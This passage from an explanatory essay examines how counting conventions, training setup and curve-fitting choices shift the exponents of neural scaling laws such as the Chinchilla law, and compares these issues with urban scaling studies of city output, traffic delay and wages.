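Their first correction was to count the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer is as large as the embedding table, and some models use the same weights for both. But looking up one row of the table takes almost no arithmetic, while the last layer multiplies by every row for each token. The 2020 estimate of compute left out these multiplications, perhaps because the two layers shared their weights.

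The omission affects small models far more, removing 94% of the parameters of the smallest model in the set and 8% of those of the largest. The largest model has 174 times as many parameters as the smallest by the full count, and about 2,500 times as many by the 2020 count.

By a rough calculation, this raises the exponent by 0.1, even though the models and training runs are the same. Suppose the true exponent is 0.5, so that parameters and tokens both rise 174-fold across the range. By the 2020 count, parameters rise 2,500-fold and compute rises 2,500 × 174, or 435,000-fold. The slope is then log 2,500 / log 435,000, which is 0.60.

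The second correction concerned the warm-up, the start of training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises from zero. In the 2020 study, the warm-up always lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models with small budgets would have done best to stop before then, but they had to train on extra text to complete the warm-up. This made the best model for a small budget look smaller than it was, which steepened the line. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

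The last correction was to tune the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, for each model size. The original batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment, was about 524,000 tokens, so the optimiser adjusted small models only a few hundred times in a compute-optimal run. Tuning reduced the batch size for the smallest model to about 41,000 tokens.

| Setup, with corrections added in order | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
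|---|---|---|
| Counting and training as in 2020 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size | 0.497 | 0.518 |

On RefinedWeb, the last layer accounts for 38% of the total drop in the exponent, and the warm-up and the tuning account for 31% each. On OpenWebText2, the last layer accounts for 48%, the warm-up for 28% and the tuning for 25%. These percentages depend on the order in which the corrections are made. Tuning lowers the RefinedWeb exponent by 0.105 when it comes last, but by 0.118 when it comes first.

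With all three corrections, the law predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget to within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size, even though that budget was about 23,000 times larger than the largest in the fit. The best number of tokens per parameter also became nearly constant across scales. On RefinedWeb, it ranged from 8 to about 1,500 in the 2020 setup and from 14 to 16 after the corrections.

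### Where the two explanations disagree

Both teams reject the explanation emphasised by Hoffmann and colleagues, that the 2020 study misjudged short training runs because it did not lower the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run's length. When Porian and colleagues matched the schedule, the exponent moved only from 0.602 to 0.571, and their final setup, which agreed with the 2022 law, used a constant learning rate. Pearce and Song got 0.49 both with matched schedules and without lowering the rate.

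Pearce and Song call counting the primary cause of the gap, but by Porian and colleagues' figures it accounts for somewhat under half. The two teams differ partly because they started from different exponents. Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, the 2020 paper's exponent after adjustment for batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the raw value of 0.88. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser but kept the old count and the old warm-up, they got 0.717, close to the adjusted figure. The old warm-up therefore also contributes to the 0.73.

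The simulation leaves out warm-up and gets exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 from counting and small sizes alone. This shows that miscounting could have produced the whole gap, but doesn't establish that it did. The retraining is better evidence of what happened in 2020, because it used about as much compute as the original study and roughly 1,000 times as much as the tiny-model test. The algebra better explains why the line bends.

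*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, points out that each law in the retraining study is based on only 16 models, with loss values interpolated between training checkpoints. The similar results on two datasets make a chance agreement unlikely, but they do not rule out a bias shared by both fits.

Only the first of the three faults is a counting error, but all three affect small models most and fade as models grow, as Porian and colleagues note. A long warm-up, for example, makes small models perform worse than they could, which changes the slope of the fitted line just as a miscount does.

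The comparison with cities is an inference, since none of these papers mentions them. The embedding table distorts the totals of small models most, and countryside inside county boundaries may have had the same effect on small cities in the American carbon dioxide data. But AI researchers could retrain the small models under either convention and see which exponent predicted a large one, while urban researchers cannot rebuild a city to see how its emissions would change. The table's share of the total also shrinks towards zero in a known way as models grow, so large models have a definite exponent that does not depend on the convention, whereas cities may not have one.

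### Miscounting on purpose

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the sizes the 2022 paper lists for its 50 models differ by 3.6% to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the listed number of layers, width and so on. A modified formula, with a 5 in place of a 4 in one term, reproduces 44 of the 50 sizes.

Refitting the law with each of the three sets of sizes did not significantly change any of the five constants, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. Sizes from the standard formula gave the steadiest ratio, which fell by 0.6 tokens per parameter with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.2 for the listed sizes.

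Then they distorted the sizes deliberately to see what it would take to break the result.

| Distortion of the parameter counts | Parameter exponent a | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every count by the same number | Unchanged | Different level, still flat |
| Add or subtract the same number everywhere | From 0.20 to 0.48 | Rises or falls with compute |
| Stretch or squeeze the counts on a logarithmic scale | Divided by the stretch | Falls or rises with compute |
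| Add random noise to each count | Slightly lower, much less certain | Higher, roughly flat, much less certain |

The exponent held when every parameter count was multiplied by the same constant, from about 1/60 up to 1,000, the largest tested. Only the prefactor A changed, to compensate for the error. At 1/250 and below, the fit broke down. If every count is twice the true one, the best ratio comes out near 10 tokens per counted parameter instead of 20, but the model and the amount of text are the same. The advice therefore still holds if its users count parameters the way they were counted for the fit.

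The additive distortion is closest to leaving out an embedding table. Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, and their smallest model had only 42 million. If the data exponent stays at 0.366, the resulting values of a imply that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.65 when 40 million parameters are subtracted and 0.43 when they are added. Subtraction therefore moves the exponent toward the 2020 result.

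Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the 2022 findings hold despite sizeable errors. They are right about errors of the size they found in the paper, but their additive test shows that leaving a large enough fixed amount out of the parameter count can change the recommendation. The 2022 study was less sensitive to such omissions than the 2020 study, partly because most of its models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million.

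In the first three rows of the table, if the counted size grows by e% whenever the true size grows by 1%, the fitted exponent is the true exponent divided by e. Multiplying every count by a constant leaves e at 1, so the fitted exponent is correct however large the constant is. Subtracting a fixed number from every count makes e greater than 1, most of all for small models, so the fitted exponent is too low and the line bends. Stretching the logarithmic scale makes e differ from 1 by the same amount at every size. This error is the hardest to detect because the points still lie on a straight line.

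Random noise does not fit this rule. It mostly widens the uncertainty but also flattens the slope a little, as errors in the horizontal variable of a regression generally do.

Porian and colleagues give a real example of a nearly constant factor. Counting the cost of attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another, raises the effective size of their models by 10% to 21%. The percentage varies little with size, and the exponents hardly change. But a variation too small to notice in the fit can still matter after extrapolating by a factor of 23,000. The predicted best model for Chinchilla's budget becomes 16 billion parameters larger.

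### Total or active parameters

Size is harder to define for many recent models because they use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count includes every expert, but compute depends on the active parameters, which are those that process a given token. Compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens.

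Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained such models with different levels of sparsity, meaning the share of experts that stay idle for each token. For a fixed compute budget, they found that as sparsity rises, the best total size rises, the best active size falls, and the model reaches a lower loss. Whether a better use of the same compute means a larger or a smaller model therefore depends on which size is counted. Results for French manufacturing jobs conflicted in a similar way under two official boundaries, but for sparse models the mechanism is clear. Idle experts add capacity without adding arithmetic, and fewer active parameters reduce the compute needed per token, so the model can train on more text.

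*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* repeated the finding in August 2026 at five compute budgets, using a different definition of sparsity.

By the rule about miscounting, the choice between total and active parameters should matter for an exponent when their ratio changes with scale. If every model in a series has the same sparsity, total parameters are roughly a constant multiple of active ones, so both counts give about the same exponent. The exponents differ when designers add experts as they scale up. For example, if active parameters grow 10-fold along a series while total parameters grow 80-fold, the exponent of loss in total parameters is only about half the exponent in active ones, since log 10 / log 80 is 0.53.

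Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to count the size of a mixture-of-experts model. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) avoids choosing between total and active parameters by including both as separate variables in its formula. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses active parameters as the size. Setting aside the overhead of choosing experts, it derives the same exponent for data as in an ordinary network. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) counts active parameters, excluding embeddings as in the 2020 convention, but tracks compute per token separately.

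A count of size or compute that predicts pretraining loss may not be the right one for other purposes. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same pretraining loss. They suggest this may be because sparser models use less compute per token, but say this needs further analysis.

### Tokens and compute

The amount of text can be miscounted too. A repeated token is usually worth less than a new one, but it adds as much to D. If larger runs repeat more of their text, the error grows with scale, and extra data looks less valuable than it is. The AI company DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 for model size on OpenWebText2, where Porian and colleagues found 0.518. They suspect that repeated text caused the difference, while DeepSeek attributed its result to the dataset's higher quality. By the same reasoning, the effect of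 synthetic text on the exponent should depend on whether its share, or its value per token, changes with the size of the run.

The usual estimate of compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, is also incomplete. Li and colleagues note that it omits computation that grows with the length of text a model handles at once, which may no longer be negligible for models that take in hundreds of thousands of tokens. Readers often cannot check such choices, because 15 of the 51 papers in the survey do not describe how they counted parameters or compute.

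The estimate also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and on inference, when the finished model generates long chains of reasoning before it answers. Which stages are counted can affect the exponent, although leaving out the later ones would change only the prefactor if they always took the same fraction of the total. The choice also matters for legal thresholds set in units of compute.

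Leaving out a growing fraction of the compute changes the measured exponent. Suppose the error rate on some test falls as total compute to the power −0.05, and that over a series of models pretraining compute rises 100-fold while the later stages go from almost nothing to half of the total. Total compute then rises 200-fold. Someone who plots the error against pretraining compute alone will find an exponent of about −0.058 and conclude that halving the error takes about 170,000 times the compute, when it actually takes about a million times.

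## Can the fitting method decide the exponent?

Two researchers can use the same data, with the same city boundaries or parameter counts, and still get different exponents. To fit a law, each must choose a curve and a rule for measuring how far the points lie from it. Most neural laws also require a computer search for the constants that minimize this distance. Urban researchers have argued mostly about the curve and the rule, while neural scaling researchers have also had trouble with the search.

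### Totals and figures per person

Cities lie close to a straight line on the plots that made urban scaling well known. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, argued that most of this closeness comes from plotting city totals. He fitted a power law to the 2006 output of 366 American metropolitan areas and got an exponent of 1.12 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.15), in line with earlier estimates. Log population explained 96% of the variation in log output.

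Shalizi then divided each city's output by its population, which gives the same law with an exponent of 0.12. But population explained only 24% of the variation in output per person. Total output contains population as a factor, so a city of 10 million will produce more than a town of 50,000 almost regardless of what anyone earns. Even if output per person were unrelated to city size, population would still explain 94% of the variation in these totals.

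Population is therefore a poor guide to how rich a city is. Predictions from the power law are typically off by about 26%, compared with 30% for predicting the same figure for every city. This is evidence against a claim Shalizi quotes from Bettencourt and West, that size is the main determinant of most characteristics of a city, but not against the exponent. The interval for output per person is the old one shifted down by 1, and it still excludes zero.

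His comparison of curves is a bigger problem for extrapolation. Besides the power law, he fitted a logarithmic curve, on which output per person rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of population; a logistic curve, which eventually levels off; and a flexible smooth curve with no set formula. All four had typical errors between 25% and 26%. Output per person in the richest area was only 5.2 times that in the poorest, too narrow a range to tell the curves apart with 366 noisy points.

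Shalizi showed that a power law can fit data well even when the data don't follow one. He generated artificial cities from the logistic curve, using the real populations and realistic scatter, and fitted a power law to them. As with the real cities, the exponent was 1.12, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 1.15 across simulations, and population explained 96% of the variation.

The choice of curve also determines whether population in the 2007 growth equation becomes infinite in a finite time, as it does under a superlinear power law. If output per person levels off, population grows at most exponentially. If output per person rises logarithmically, population grows faster than exponentially but always remains finite.

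Bettencourt and colleagues were replying to this criticism when they admitted in 2013 that other curves often fit. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) quotes them as saying that the others fit "well (but not better)" in most cases, which only makes them viable too. That is a fair defence of the power law as a summary, but it concedes that the data can't distinguish between curves that diverge for larger cities. Shalizi's logistic curve fitted very slightly better, though he advises against reading much into the difference. He had also objected that no theory predicted a power law for city economies. Two years later, Bettencourt published a derivation that supplied one.

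Shalizi proposed that large cities are richer because they host specialised services, such as finance, that need a large customer base. When he added the output shares of four such industries to the model, for the 133 areas with complete data, the exponent for output per person fell from 0.12 to −0.003, with a standard error of 0.028. But if population growth attracts banks and consultants, size raises output through the industry mix, and controlling for that mix removes the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Shalizi considers it implausible that extra residents would automatically change a city's industries. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* adds that the usual fits don't address reverse causality, such as rich cities attracting people.

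### How the assumed noise changes the verdict

Ordinary least squares on logarithms assumes that cities of every size scatter around the line by the same percentage, though few users state this. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, tested what happens when the assumption changes. They described the scatter with a second power law, in which the variance of a quantity grows as its expected value to the power δ. A δ of 2 gives the constant percentage scatter that ordinary least squares assumes. With a δ of 1, typical of a sum of many independent contributions, the percentage scatter is smaller in larger cities.

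The value of δ determines which cities control the slope. If percentage scatter is smaller for large cities, the fitted line must pass close to them. If it is constant, a village counts as much as a metropolis, and there are far more villages. *The statistical physics of Cities* describes this imbalance as Zipf's law, under which a country's tenth-largest city has roughly a tenth of the population of its largest. In Brazil, half the population lives in the 201 largest of 5,565 municipalities, and the smaller half of the municipalities holds only 8%. An ordinary least squares fit therefore mostly reflects small municipalities, where few Brazilians live.

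Leitão and colleagues fitted 15 datasets with five models. Four assume either lognormal or Gaussian noise, with δ either fixed or estimated. Lognormal noise is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and Gaussian noise is symmetrical on an ordinary one. The fifth model gives equal weight to every person instead of every city. It assigns patents, dollars or miles of road to individuals at random, with odds that depend on the size of their city. The table shows some of the exponents.

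| Quantity | Least squares on logarithms | Lognormal, δ estimated | Gaussian, δ estimated | Equal weight per person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.12 | Superlinear |
| US roads | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Sublinear |
| UK income | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.06 | Linear |
| OECD patents | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.08 | Linear |
| EU cinema attendance | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.06 | Inconclusive |
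| EU theatres | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.09 | Inconclusive |
| AIDS deaths in Brazil | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.04 | Sublinear |

To reach a verdict on each dataset, they compared each model with a version whose exponent was fixed at 1, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. They generally accepted a verdict only if the best lognormal and the best Gaussian model agreed. They classified four of the 15 datasets as linear, four as superlinear and three as sublinear, and found the other four inconclusive.

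The exponents for American output and roads, two of the central cases for urban scaling, barely change with the noise model, while the exponent for European cinema attendance changes from strongly superlinear to linear. The Brazilian figures suggest that no single power law fits, since the sublinear exponents describe the small municipalities and the exponent of 1.04 describes the large ones. Small places largely determine a least-squares line, which also explains why the minimum population mattered so much in France, where a cut-off removes those places.

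In 12 of the 15 datasets, the scatter was incompatible with all five models. A confidence interval is valid only if its noise model is valid, so for those 12 datasets, an interval that excludes 1 doesn't establish that scaling is nonlinear.

### Increasing returns from small samples

Gomez-Lievano and colleagues showed that small samples from a lognormal distribution can make increasing returns appear where none exist. Suppose every worker's output comes from the same distribution in every city, and the logarithm of output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The most productive workers, about one in 740, then produce half of all output. A sample of 100 workers usually contains none of them, so its average is usually much too low. A sample of a million contains about 1,350, and its average is typically within about 10% of the true one. If larger cities have larger samples,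 output per worker therefore appears to rise with city size, even though location has no effect on output.

This bias becomes serious when the smallest sample is below roughly e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms. For s = 3, that threshold is 90 workers. For a complete count of 50,000 workers, the bias would be serious only if s exceeded 4.6, which would mean that one worker in six produces at least 100 times as much as the median worker. Wages are far less unequal than that, so the bias can't explain the American wage exponent. The bias is a greater risk in surveys with few respondents in each town, and for quantities such as patents that a handful of people or firms may dominate.

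### An optimiser that stopped too early

Prediction losses lie much closer to their fitted curve than city wages do, so the noise model matters less for neural networks. But the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has five constants (the floor E, the prefactors A and B, and the exponents a and b). No direct calculation gives their best values, so an optimiser has to start from a guess and improve it step by step.

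*Chinchilla Scaling*, by Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, showed that this search had gone wrong in 2022. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. Refitting the formula changed the exponent for data from 0.285 to 0.366 and the floor from 1.69 to 1.82.

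One of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed the cause. The team had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up. Averaging does not change which constants fit best, but it makes the error, and each improvement in it, hundreds of times smaller. The optimiser stops once improvements are negligible, so it stopped before reaching the minimum.

The same fault produced confidence intervals that were far too narrow. To estimate uncertainty, researchers often refit a law to many random resamples of the data and see how much the constants vary. In 2022 the optimiser hardly moved from its starting point in any of these refits, so the constants hardly varied. The published interval for the exponent linking the best model size to compute ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues, using 240 runs, found an interval about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the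 square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would need about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

At Chinchilla's compute budget, the 2022 constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refitted ones imply about 20. The corrected value matches the 2022 paper's other two methods and how Chinchilla was actually trained, so the correction strengthened the paper's main recommendation. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, and using the rounded value overestimates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

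Even after the correction, some of the constants were poorly determined. The estimate of B was 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, while the exponents had standard errors of only 0.02. B is hard to estimate because a larger B with a slightly larger exponent predicts nearly the same losses within the data.

### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied how far such equally good fits can diverge at larger scales under the fitting procedure that many teams have copied from Hoffmann and colleagues. For each training run, the procedure takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss, and applies a penalty called the Huber loss. The penalty grows with the square of the difference up to 0.001, or about 0.1% of the loss. Beyond that it grows only in proportion to the difference, so that a few odd runs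 can't dominate the fit. The average penalty is called the fitting loss. It measures how badly the curve fits and is separate from the language models' own prediction loss.

An optimiser that always moves downhill can stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest one. The 2022 procedure therefore runs it from 4,500 starting points, which combine five values for the floor, six for each of the two prefactors and five for each of the two exponents, and keeps the best result. The procedure doesn't show how much better the best possible fit would be.

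Mlodozeniec and Frei get that information from a technique called branch and bound. They first rewrite the formula so that raising any of its constants can only raise the predicted losses. They then consider a box of possible fits, defined by a lowest and a highest value for each constant. The lowest values together give the lowest prediction for each run, and the highest values give the highest. If a run's measured loss lies outside this interval, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the interval. Averaging the penalties for these unavoidable errors gives a lower limit on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.

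The algorithm discards a box if its limit is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and calculates a limit for each half. It stops when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining limit, which proves that no fit in the range searched is better by more than that tolerance. Grids of 3,125 starting points, close to the 2022 default, gave fitting losses 2% to 180% above the minimum found this way.

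Even if a search finds the best fit, many others will be almost as good. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for it in four published scaling ladders. Apple's has 149 runs, the open Delphi suite has 81, and the data digitised from the Chinchilla and Llama 3 papers cover 123 and 133. For each ladder, they made the standard fit, then searched all fits at least as good as that one for the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest training compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the ladder, the compute needed to reach the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the two extremes.

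An ordinary local search found the ends of these ranges and may have missed more extreme values, so under the criterion used, the ranges can be too narrow but not too wide. Certifying the range for a five-constant formula at such tight tolerances would have taken more computing power than was available. But the criterion admits some poor fits. Where the standard fit's error is well above the minimum, another fit can match it without being good, so finding a better standard fit would narrow the range. The range also doesn't show how probable each value is, and the true value could easily lie near the middle.

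They did certify an example with three constants and ten artificial data points. At 300 times the range, two fits whose fitting losses differ by less than 0.12% give estimates of the compute needed that differ by a factor of 75. They built the data by joining two power laws in the middle so that several curves would fit well. The example therefore proves that a nearly perfect search can leave this much ambiguity, but not that it usually does.

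Factors like 14 and 146 in compute correspond to much smaller differences in loss. For the Chinchilla ladder, 300 times the compute of the largest run is close to the compute used for Chinchilla. By the 2022 formula, multiplying compute by 14 at that point lowers the total loss by about 4%, and multiplying it by 146 lowers it by about 7%. Developers can therefore predict the loss of a large run to within a few per cent from a ladder whose forecast of the compute needed to reach a given loss may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

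### Runs along a single ratio

Some of this ambiguity comes from the choice of training runs. Many teams train a series of models of different sizes on the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20, because that ratio is efficient for a single model. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows why fixing the ratio makes it nearly impossible to separate the effect of parameters from that of data.

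If D = kN in every run, the additive formula becomes

L = E + A × N^(−a) + B × k^(−b) × N^(−b)

When the two exponents are equal, this simplifies to L = E + (A + B × k^(−a)) × N^(−a). The runs then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. For example, if both exponents are 0.35 and k is 20 tokens per parameter, the sum is about 750 both for a law with A = 400 and B = 1,000 and for one with A = 610 and B = 400. Runs at that ratio can't be used to distinguish the two laws. But for a model with a billion parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, the reducible loss is 0.39 under the first law and 0.48 under the second. The best ratio under this formula is (B/A)^(1/a), which is about 14 tokens per parameter for the first law and about 0.3 for the second.

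The real exponents are close but probably not equal. With the 2022 values of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio of the data term to the parameter term changes as N^0.06, which is only 18% over a 15-fold range of model sizes. The fit has to separate the two terms using that change alone. Kricheli and colleagues measure the difficulty with a condition number, which compares how precisely the data determine the best-determined and worst-determined combinations of A and B. This number grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap quadruples it.

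The mixing of population with land area in Ribeiro and colleagues' emissions data looks like the same problem as in the neural paper, although that paper doesn't discuss cities.

Kricheli and colleagues also tested this with about 1,900 small models of 5 million to 77 million parameters. A narrow design used 12 ratios from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter. A wide design combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, giving ratios from roughly 0.2 to 55. They fitted four formulas on five text collections and predicted the losses of models outside both designs. Fits to the narrow design explained more of the variation in the data they were fitted to (98.5% against 95.3%), but the wide fits explained more on the new models (93.2% against 83.7%) and had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

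The 1,500 comparisons aren't independent, because they come from only 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage, each repeated with different random seeds for the fitting. The wide design still had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. On published data from other teams, some of it from much larger models, wide and narrow designs of equal size each did better about equally often in the main test. The algebra holds at any scale, but it is still unclear how much a wide design helps with models of a billion parameters or more.

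Of the 24 published designs checked, 11 met the authors' threshold for separating the two terms. Hoffmann and colleagues' design was one of them, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the 13 failures were fairly mild. A single ratio is enough for a developer who only wants to predict larger models trained at that ratio, because only the sum in brackets matters there. It isn't enough for choosing a new ratio or for saying how much of an improvement came from data.

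### When the formula is wrong

The additive formula implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated this effect directly from measured losses and found that it does depend on model size. Increasing parameters and text together helps more than the two separate gains would suggest. To allow for this, they added one exponent, k (no relation to the ratio above):

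L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1, this is the 2022 formula. They fitted both versions to 302 runs from the published Farseer collection and to the smaller runs in their own grid. With unlimited text, the reducible loss falls as N to the power −a × k, so the two versions' exponents can be compared.

| Runs and formula | Floor E | Exponent of reducible loss in parameters | Error on much larger runs |
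|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, k fixed at 1 | 0.45 | −0.27 | 2.5% |
| Farseer, k = 0.41 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 2.3% |
| Own grid, k fixed at 1 | 1.75 | −0.34 | 5.2% |
| Own grid, k = 0.31 | 1.14 | −0.23 | 0.7% |

On Farseer, the extra constant halves the exponent but hardly changes the error on much larger runs. The formula's errors are about a third as large when only the model size goes beyond the fitted range, and about half as large when only the amount of text does. On the authors' own grid, it improves every kind of prediction. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k is much closer to 1 and the new formula has little advantage.

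Videau and colleagues don't believe that the lowest possible loss on Farseer is near zero. A smaller k and a higher floor both make the loss fall more slowly at large scales, so a fit can exchange one for the other. None of their runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off. So the reducible share of the loss, and with it the exponent, depends partly on the formula.

The choice of formula also affects how developers should allocate their compute. On Farseer, as compute grows, the best number of tokens per parameter stays almost constant under the additive formula but falls under the new one. At ten times the compute in the data, the two formulas' optimal ratios differ by a factor of about ten. On the paper's own grid, the ratio under the new formula rises with compute, so the direction of the trend isn't a general law either.

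*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) allows for much larger departures. Its formula extends a broken power law, which looks like several straight segments joined by smooth bends on a logarithmic plot. When only one measure of size varies, each bend adds three constants, for its position, sharpness and change in slope. The full version lets parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate vary together. It can also describe losses that rise again, for example when a model trains too long on the same text. The paper reports considerably more accurate extrapolations than earlier formulas gave on a varied set of tasks.

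More constants don't guarantee better forecasts, though. In Videau and colleagues' tests, an earlier formula with nine constants did worse than their six-constant one in most comparisons, perhaps partly because it is harder to fit. If a bend lies beyond the largest run and has not yet begun to affect the slope, no formula can locate it from the smaller runs. Extrapolating a power law assumes that there is no such bend, just as the urban version assumes that cities have no special size.

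### Practices that narrow the range

The easiest improvement is to publish the training runs and the fitting code. Besiroglu and colleagues had to read losses from the colours of a chart, which limited their precision to about 0.01. Li and colleagues found in their survey that teams use very different formulas, fitting losses, optimisers and starting points, and often don't report them. If the runs are available, anyone can repeat a fit with a finer grid or check it by branch and bound.

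Mlodozeniec and Frei describe two different search methods that can also help. One jumps at random between local minima. The other searches only over the exponents, because the floor and prefactors then follow from a simple regression. The second method is faster and more reliable, but it requires squared errors on the plain loss, and in their experience the usual logarithmic errors extrapolate better. They also report a bias in one of the other two methods from 2022, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget even though the true curve isn't a parabola.

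The choice of runs can matter more than the optimiser, since no optimiser can recover information the runs don't contain. Kricheli and colleagues suggest training at two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with half the runs at each and the model sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Developers can calculate the condition number of such a plan before training anything. Videau and colleagues save compute by training small models on varying amounts of text and models of varying size on little text, but no large models on a lot of text. On Farseer this took about a tenth of the compute, and their formula still predicted the much larger runs to within 1.5%. The additive formula was off by nearly 10% with the same runs, so a design that saves compute can depend heavily on having the right formula.

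Developers can choose between formulas by setting aside their largest runs and checking which formula predicts them. A close fit to the other runs isn't enough. In both of Videau and colleagues' collections, the additive formula explained over 99% of the variation in random held-out runs but still made the larger errors at the edges. If several formulas predict the largest runs well, developers could sensibly borrow Leitão and colleagues' rule for cities and accept a conclusion only when the best models of different kinds agree on it.

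Developers can also report the highest and lowest forecasts among all near-optimal fits instead of a single curve, as Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend. If that range is too wide for the decision, they can add the runs that would narrow it most. One recent method chooses each new run by how much it is expected to reduce the forecast's uncertainty relative to the run's cost.

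## Does a comparison across cities show what one city will do as it grows?

An urban exponent may not describe what happens when a city grows, even if researchers agree on city boundaries and the fit is sound. Most published exponents are cross-sectional (measured across cities at one date) rather than longitudinal (measured along one city's history), because data covering a whole country at one date are common and long histories of single cities are scarce. A mayor who wants to know how another 100,000 residents would affect wages or traffic needs something closer to a longitudinal exponent.

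The two exponents agree if all cities follow the same path and the large ones are further along it. The geographer Denise Pumain describes this as an assumption of ergodicity. In physics, a system is ergodic if watching one member for a long time gives the same picture as looking at many members at once. This is a strong assumption to make about cities. Central Paris in 1840 and Phoenix in 1990 both had about a million inhabitants, but few people would expect Phoenix to repeat Paris's later history.

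### Traffic delays in 101 American cities

That example comes from *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (Depersin and Barthelemy, 2017), which uses a dataset that allows both comparisons. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute estimated the hours drivers lost to congestion in 101 American cities each year from 1982 to 2014. Depersin and Barthelemy measured city size by the number of car commuters, which is about 35% of the population, and reached the same conclusions with total population.

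Across cities, the exponent for total delay was 1.23 in 2014. The yearly values vary by about 20% but stay above 1, and a single fit to all 3,333 points gives 1.36. If an exponent of 1.36 also held within cities, doubling the number of commuters would multiply total delay by 2.6.

Hardly any city behaved that way. In 31 cities, delay followed a fairly steady power law, but the exponents averaged 2.46. At that exponent, doubling the number of commuters multiplies delay by 5.5. Only Phoenix (1.20) and Sarasota (1.45) had exponents below 1.5. In another 43 cities, the exponent changed abruptly, averaging 5.35 before the break and 1.32 after it. The other 27 had several breaks or no clear pattern.

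In Birmingham, Alabama, delay grew with an exponent of 5.7 until 1998, then roughly in proportion to the number of commuters. The distance driven per commuter also rose until 1998, then slowly fell. In Albuquerque, delay per commuter fell after the break even though the city kept growing. Akron and Albuquerque once had the same number of commuters and the same delay, though not necessarily in the same year, and then diverged. Depersin and Barthelemy conclude that delay depends on a city's history as well as its size.

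City size probably doesn't explain the very high exponents. With an exponent of 5.35, 10% more commuters would mean 67% more delay. Delay more likely rose for other reasons while the number of commuters barely changed. In some of the cities, the number of commuters grew by only a fifth in 33 years, which is a very small range for estimating an exponent.

### Wages in 73 Swedish labour markets

Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, objected that traffic is a poor test because transport policies and commuting patterns change for reasons that are hard to separate from city size. He instead used wages from Swedish population registers for 73 labour markets from 1990 to 2012. To limit the influence of social change, he included only fully employed men born in Sweden (1.12 million) and measured a city's size by how many of these men worked there.

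His exponents are for the average wage, so anything above 0 is superlinear.

| Comparison | Exponent of average wage | Higher wage per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| Across labour markets, 1990 | 0.027 | 1.9% |
| Across labour markets, 2012 | 0.039 | 2.7% |
| Within labour markets, no controls | 0.819 | 76% |
| Within, controlling for GDP per person and education | 0.191 | 14% |
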